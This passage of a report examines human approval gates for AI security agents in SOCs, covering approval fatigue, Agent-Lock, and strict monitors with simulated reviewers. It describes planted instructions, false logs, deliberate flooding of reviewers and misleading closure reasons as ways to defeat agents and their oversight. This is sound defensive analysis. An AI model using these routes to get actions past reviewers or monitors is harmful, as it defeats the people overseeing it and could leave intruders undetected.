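Comparing the first two screens would show whether more facts help, and comparing the second and third would show whether the arrangement of the facts helps. Comparing the last two would show whether the summary weakens the effect of the evidence beside it, as the explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

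The alerts should be old ones from the analysts' own SOC, so they can use what they know about their network. The analysts would have to work in a copy of the queue, because tampering with live alerts could let a real intruder through. The researchers who built the university's companion also found controlled experiments impractical in its daily work.

Every tampered case needs a matching untampered case with the same kind of explanation, such as a security test that really was scheduled. Otherwise, an analyst could do well by refusing every closure that mentions a test. The planted text should already have misled a current model, and some of it should come from attackers who know what the panel shows and write for the analyst. A few other cases should contain a mistake in the panel itself, such as a wrong label, and the researchers should report results for these separately.

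Six tampered cases in 300 would be a rate of 2%, which is still higher than most analysts are likely to see but far lower than in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At 33 seconds each, 300 decisions would take just under three hours, which researchers could spread over several shifts.

The number of analysts needed depends on the size of the effect. If analysts approve 90% of tampered requests with the summary alone and 60% with the panel, about 30 tampered requests per screen would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten analysts per screen would provide 60, which leaves some room because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

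Detecting a difference as small as the one between the full log and the ledger would take about 460 tampered requests per screen, or more than 150 analysts for those two screens alone. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a study of alert screens with 25 students and 15 practitioners. If all 40 participants were practitioners, a study of that size could show whether evidence helps at all, but probably not which of two good layouts is better.

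The researchers should decide in advance how large an increase in false refusals they would accept. They should also log how long each decision takes, which records the analyst opens and how confident the analyst feels. After each refusal, they should ask the analyst why, because someone who refuses a tampered closure on a hunch may not refuse the next one.

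## Which decisions should wait for a person?

A decision should wait for a person when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to notice, as long as the person has time to check the evidence. Every extra request leaves the approver less time for the others, so a SOC that sends everything for approval may get worse decisions than one that sends half.

### One analyst's shift

Suppose an analyst receives 400 approval requests per shift and has two hours to review them, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The table uses the median decision times from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

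| Screen | Time to read all 400 | Requests read in two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 1.8 hours | All 400 |
| Exact action | 2.6 hours | About 308 |
| Full log | 4.3 hours | About 187 |
| Ledger | 3.7 hours | About 217 |

The analyst can review every request within two hours only by using the short description, and volunteers who used it approved 55% of unsafe requests. Volunteers who used the ledger approved 24%, but it would leave the analyst no time for 183 of the requests. If the analyst approved those unread to clear the queue, about 59% of all unsafe requests would be approved, more than with the short description. Under that practice, the ledger does better only when fewer than about 365 requests arrive. With 200 requests, the analyst could use the ledger for every one and have nine minutes left.

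These totals are probably too low, because a few slow decisions can add a lot of time without changing the median.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that the analyst reads the last request as carefully as the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers that suggests otherwise. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

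Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. They also had no projects of their own at risk. But one dangerous request among many harmless ones is closer to conditions in a SOC than an even mix of the two.

People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users probably reject some of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they have a safety concern.

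Similar changes can happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

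Other users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise they could face hundreds of prompts per session.

An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting a malicious one approved.

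Turan acknowledges that the benefit of asking less often follows almost directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires. Still, Kodathala and colleagues found that flooding their own simulated approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with a trusted card. A SOC is especially exposed to such floods because an outsider can create alerts just by failing to log in.

### The case for acting without approval

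Supporters of automatic response argue that attackers move faster than people can approve a response. At 33 seconds per decision, an isolation request with 52 others ahead of it would wait about 29 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) says the average intruder takes that long to move beyond the first machine. Carignan (2026), writing for the security company Darktrace in *When Guardrails Break*, argues that relying only on human response is no longer viable.

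Reviewing every decision also removes much of the reason for having an agent. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, writes that an agent reviewed this way is "merely a recommender system". The organisation pays for an agent that can investigate in a minute, but still has to wait for someone to read the result.

Software may also review commands better than people do. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its test, and the testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

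In that test, however, the danger was visible in the command, which it isn't in case A.

### The case for keeping some gates

Carignan accepts that a badly chosen response can isolate the wrong machine or do more damage than the original incident. Darktrace therefore favours narrow actions, such as blocking one unusual connection. Anthropic still advises that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to Darktrace, Microsoft's Perception, a team of security agents released in November 2026, also leaves high-impact actions for people to approve.

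Attackers may deliberately trigger an automatic response. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) cites a SANS Institute paper warning that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use Defender's automatic response to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. This would be case B on a much larger scale.

Microsoft requires 99% precision before Defender isolates a device, so about one isolation in a hundred would be a mistake. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (trackr.live, 2026) points out that this is a design target and that the error rate in any particular company could be higher.

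A simple comparison shows where automation makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is compromised, *D* the harm from waiting if it is, and *W* the harm from isolating it if it isn't. Isolating immediately is better when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop loses half an hour of work, and waiting during a real attack loses ten hours. Immediate isolation is then better if *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above about 5%. For a payroll server, suppose a wrong isolation loses 100 hours and waiting during a real attack loses 50. The threshold rises to about 67%, so the same evidence could justify isolating the laptop automatically but asking a person about the server.

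### Agent-Lock

Addington's Agent-Lock, presented at an NDSS security conference workshop in February 2026, automates low-risk, reversible steps and sends uncertain or high-impact ones to a person. It works in three steps:

1. The agent fills in a fixed form with the action, the target, the supporting evidence, the source of that evidence and a plan for undoing the action.
2. Ordinary code checks the form against company records, such as how critical the machine is, whether a change ticket applies and how many disruptive actions the agent has recently taken.
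3. The code allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person.

Agent-Lock blocks any attempt to isolate or shut down the most critical machines, whatever the logs contain. It treats a machine missing from the inventory as critical. If an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, Agent-Lock sends the decision to a person.

Addington tested a GPT-4 agent five times on each of 50 synthetic cases. Twenty were real threats and 15 were unusual but harmless. Ten contained planted instructions, and five contained false logs that implicated the company's own machines, as in case B.

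| Result | Agent alone | Fixed form only | Agent-Lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct action carried out on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| The same on planted instructions and false logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The cost was that Agent-Lock wrongly blocked 6% of valid actions. The check on the evidence's source mattered most. With it, none of the ten planted instructions succeeded, and without it eight did. (Eight of the 15 cases in the last row would be 53%, far above the unprotected agent's 22%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

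The test covered single proposals but not the limits on sequences of actions, and nobody played the analyst who receives the difficult cases. The published sample rule for blocking an address checks only the first source the agent lists, so an agent could satisfy it by listing a trusted source first.

Agent-Lock's list of action types doesn't include closing an alert. A SOC that added it might reasonably classify closing an alert as low-risk and reversible, and so automate the decision that the attacker in case A wants.

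### A simulated reviewer behind strict rules

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, examined what human review adds to strict rules. They gave an agent 13 tasks and rated harmful actions from 3 (writing a file) to 10 (sending out confidential data). Their strictest monitor, a program outside the model, allowed only the actions that the user's task needed. In the hardest test, the attacker controlled the model completely and tried every attack in the researchers' collection.

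| Protection | Average harm out of 10 | Runs with a severe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.00 | 100% |
| Strict monitor | 0.69 | 0% |
| Strict monitor, with review of severe actions | 0.69 | 0% |
| Strict monitor, with review triggered by tainted evidence | 0.26 | 0% |
| Review without a monitor | 10.00 | 100% |

Reviewing severe actions added nothing because the monitor had already blocked them all. The improvement came from also reviewing milder actions that the agent took after reading untrusted content.

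All the human-review results are simulated. The reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task that reach the reviewer, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. At *L* = 0.57, the rate in the tainted-evidence test, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful requests at first but 36% after ten earlier harmful requests. The reviewer also refuses 2% of legitimate requests.

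Without a monitor, the attacker can keep submitting harmful requests. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches each one with 90% probability would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of approving at least one of 25. Aljumaily and colleagues got almost the same figure when they removed fatigue from the simulation.

A fixed limit on requests per task again bounded the share of runs with severe actions. When the system refused every request after the first, severe actions occurred in 17% of runs. The share was 37% with a limit of two and 98% with a limit of eight. A limit of one reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%, but a limit of two barely reduced it.

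The 90% starting point looks optimistic compared with Anthropic's 13.6%. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% and never tired, review would reduce the remaining harm from 0.69 to about 0.60 instead of 0.26. The formula also doesn't account for what the reviewer sees on the screen.

The evidence for the monitor is better, since the researchers also tested it with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded with the monitor in place. Every successful attack put false information into a report the agent was allowed to write. A false reason for closing an alert is the same kind of attack, so strict rules about permitted actions won't stop it.

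A SOC also can't copy the review trigger directly, because nearly every security alert involves untrusted content, so almost every decision would go to a person. In the simulation, 40% of ordinary tasks involved such content. The evidence panel's "unsupported" label would be a narrower trigger.

### Isolate first, review afterwards

A SOC can isolate a workstation first and have a person review the evidence while the isolation is in force. Microsoft's automatic isolation ends by itself, and an analyst can lift it sooner. Isolation disconnects a real intruder at once, and if the SOC sets the limit at 30 minutes, a mistake interrupts an employee's work for half an hour. An analyst then decides whether to extend it.

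Servers need a narrower first step. According to trackr.live, Defender can block particular ports and directions of traffic on critical machines, such as those that manage logins, while leaving their essential functions running. In case B, the SOC could block the outside address at the remote-access system and leave the payroll server alone until someone has read the login records. This would deal with the real source of the failed logins without relying on the agent's accusation.

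Isolation is reversible only if the release works. According to trackr.live, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with Defender once isolated, and Microsoft's emergency release script needs certain Windows updates. A SOC should test the release first. It should also cap automatic isolations per hour, so that an attacker can't use false evidence to disconnect a whole department.

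### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. One Defender setting waits for approval before cleaning up files. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* states that a request left unanswered for seven days counts as rejected. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) confirms that the rule still applied in August. Everywan, which sells managed security, warns that some older Defender customers have this setting by default and may have let proposed clean-ups expire for years.

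*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five agent programs it tested wait indefinitely for a person to answer an approval request. It recommends that these requests stay open until a person answers.

Treating silence as a refusal is safe when the request is to close an alert, because the alert stays open, but when the request is for containment, it leaves the intruder connected. The 50 minutes that CrowdStrike's example gives an approver is longer than the average intruder needs. A SOC could instead decide in advance that an unanswered request to isolate a workstation starts a short isolation and alerts a second analyst. The log should record that nobody answered, so that it doesn't look as if someone approved.

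Limits on approval requests should also depend on whether the attacker wants the action approved or refused. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the attacker wanted actions to go ahead, so refusing every request past the limit was safe. An intruder may instead want a SOC to refuse containment. If containment requests share one limit, the intruder can use it up with false alarms before the agent asks to isolate the machine that matters. The SOC should therefore merge duplicate requests, set limits per source, and exempt requests about important machines.

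### Why closing an alert may need the stricter gate

Somebody has to discover that an alert was closed by mistake before they can reopen it. This weakens the case for automating closure first, even though closure does well on the usual tests of disruption and reversibility because it disconnects nothing and anyone can reopen the alert with a click.

| | Isolating a laptop | Closing an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
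| Effect of waiting for a person | A real intruder gains time | The alert stays in the queue |
| Who notices a mistake | The laptop's user, within minutes | Usually nobody |
| What reverses a mistake | The time limit | Someone who has a reason to look again |

The speed argument doesn't apply to closures either. A faster closure saves analysts work, but it doesn't stop an attack any sooner. Automating closures therefore has a smaller benefit, and a mistaken closure can leave an intruder undisturbed for weeks.

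A SOC can still automate many closures by using the earlier list of required records. Software could close an alert if it found the matching record, such as an entry in the test schedule, and leave every other alert for a person.

This rule takes a lot of time to follow. Suppose 140 of the 400 requests in the earlier shift are closures with no matching record. They would take 77 minutes at 33 seconds each, but 23 hours if each needs a ten-minute investigation. The SOC can reduce the number of these closures by recording its tests and scanners properly and by fixing detection rules that constantly produce false alarms. It will probably still have to close some low-priority alerts after only a brief look.

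### Re-examining closed alerts

The SOC can check those decisions later by reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts. The second analyst should start from the raw records, without seeing the agent's summary or the first verdict. Random selection matters because the text an attacker writes to make an alert look routine can't affect whether that alert is sampled.

In the earlier worked example, about 0.77% of approved closures were attacks. If *q* is the share of closures that are wrong and *n* the number re-examined, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong closure is

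1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.77%, the chance of finding at least one attack is 54% for 100 closures and 90% for 300. If the second analyst recognises only 39% of the attacks, the rate at which programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed hidden defects, the chance for 300 closures falls to 59%. At ten minutes each, 300 investigations take 50 hours.

A sample of this size measures how well the gate works but protects few individual machines. If the SOC closes 10,000 alerts a month, any particular missed attack has a 3% chance of being among the 300. The SOC can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from closures that involved important servers or relied on text written by an outsider. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. The SOC has to re-examine the closures before the log platform deletes the records.

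The SOC should share the results with the analysts who approved the closures. When a re-examination finds a missed attack, the SOC should also search its other closures for the same explanation, because an attacker whose cover story worked once has good reason to reuse it.
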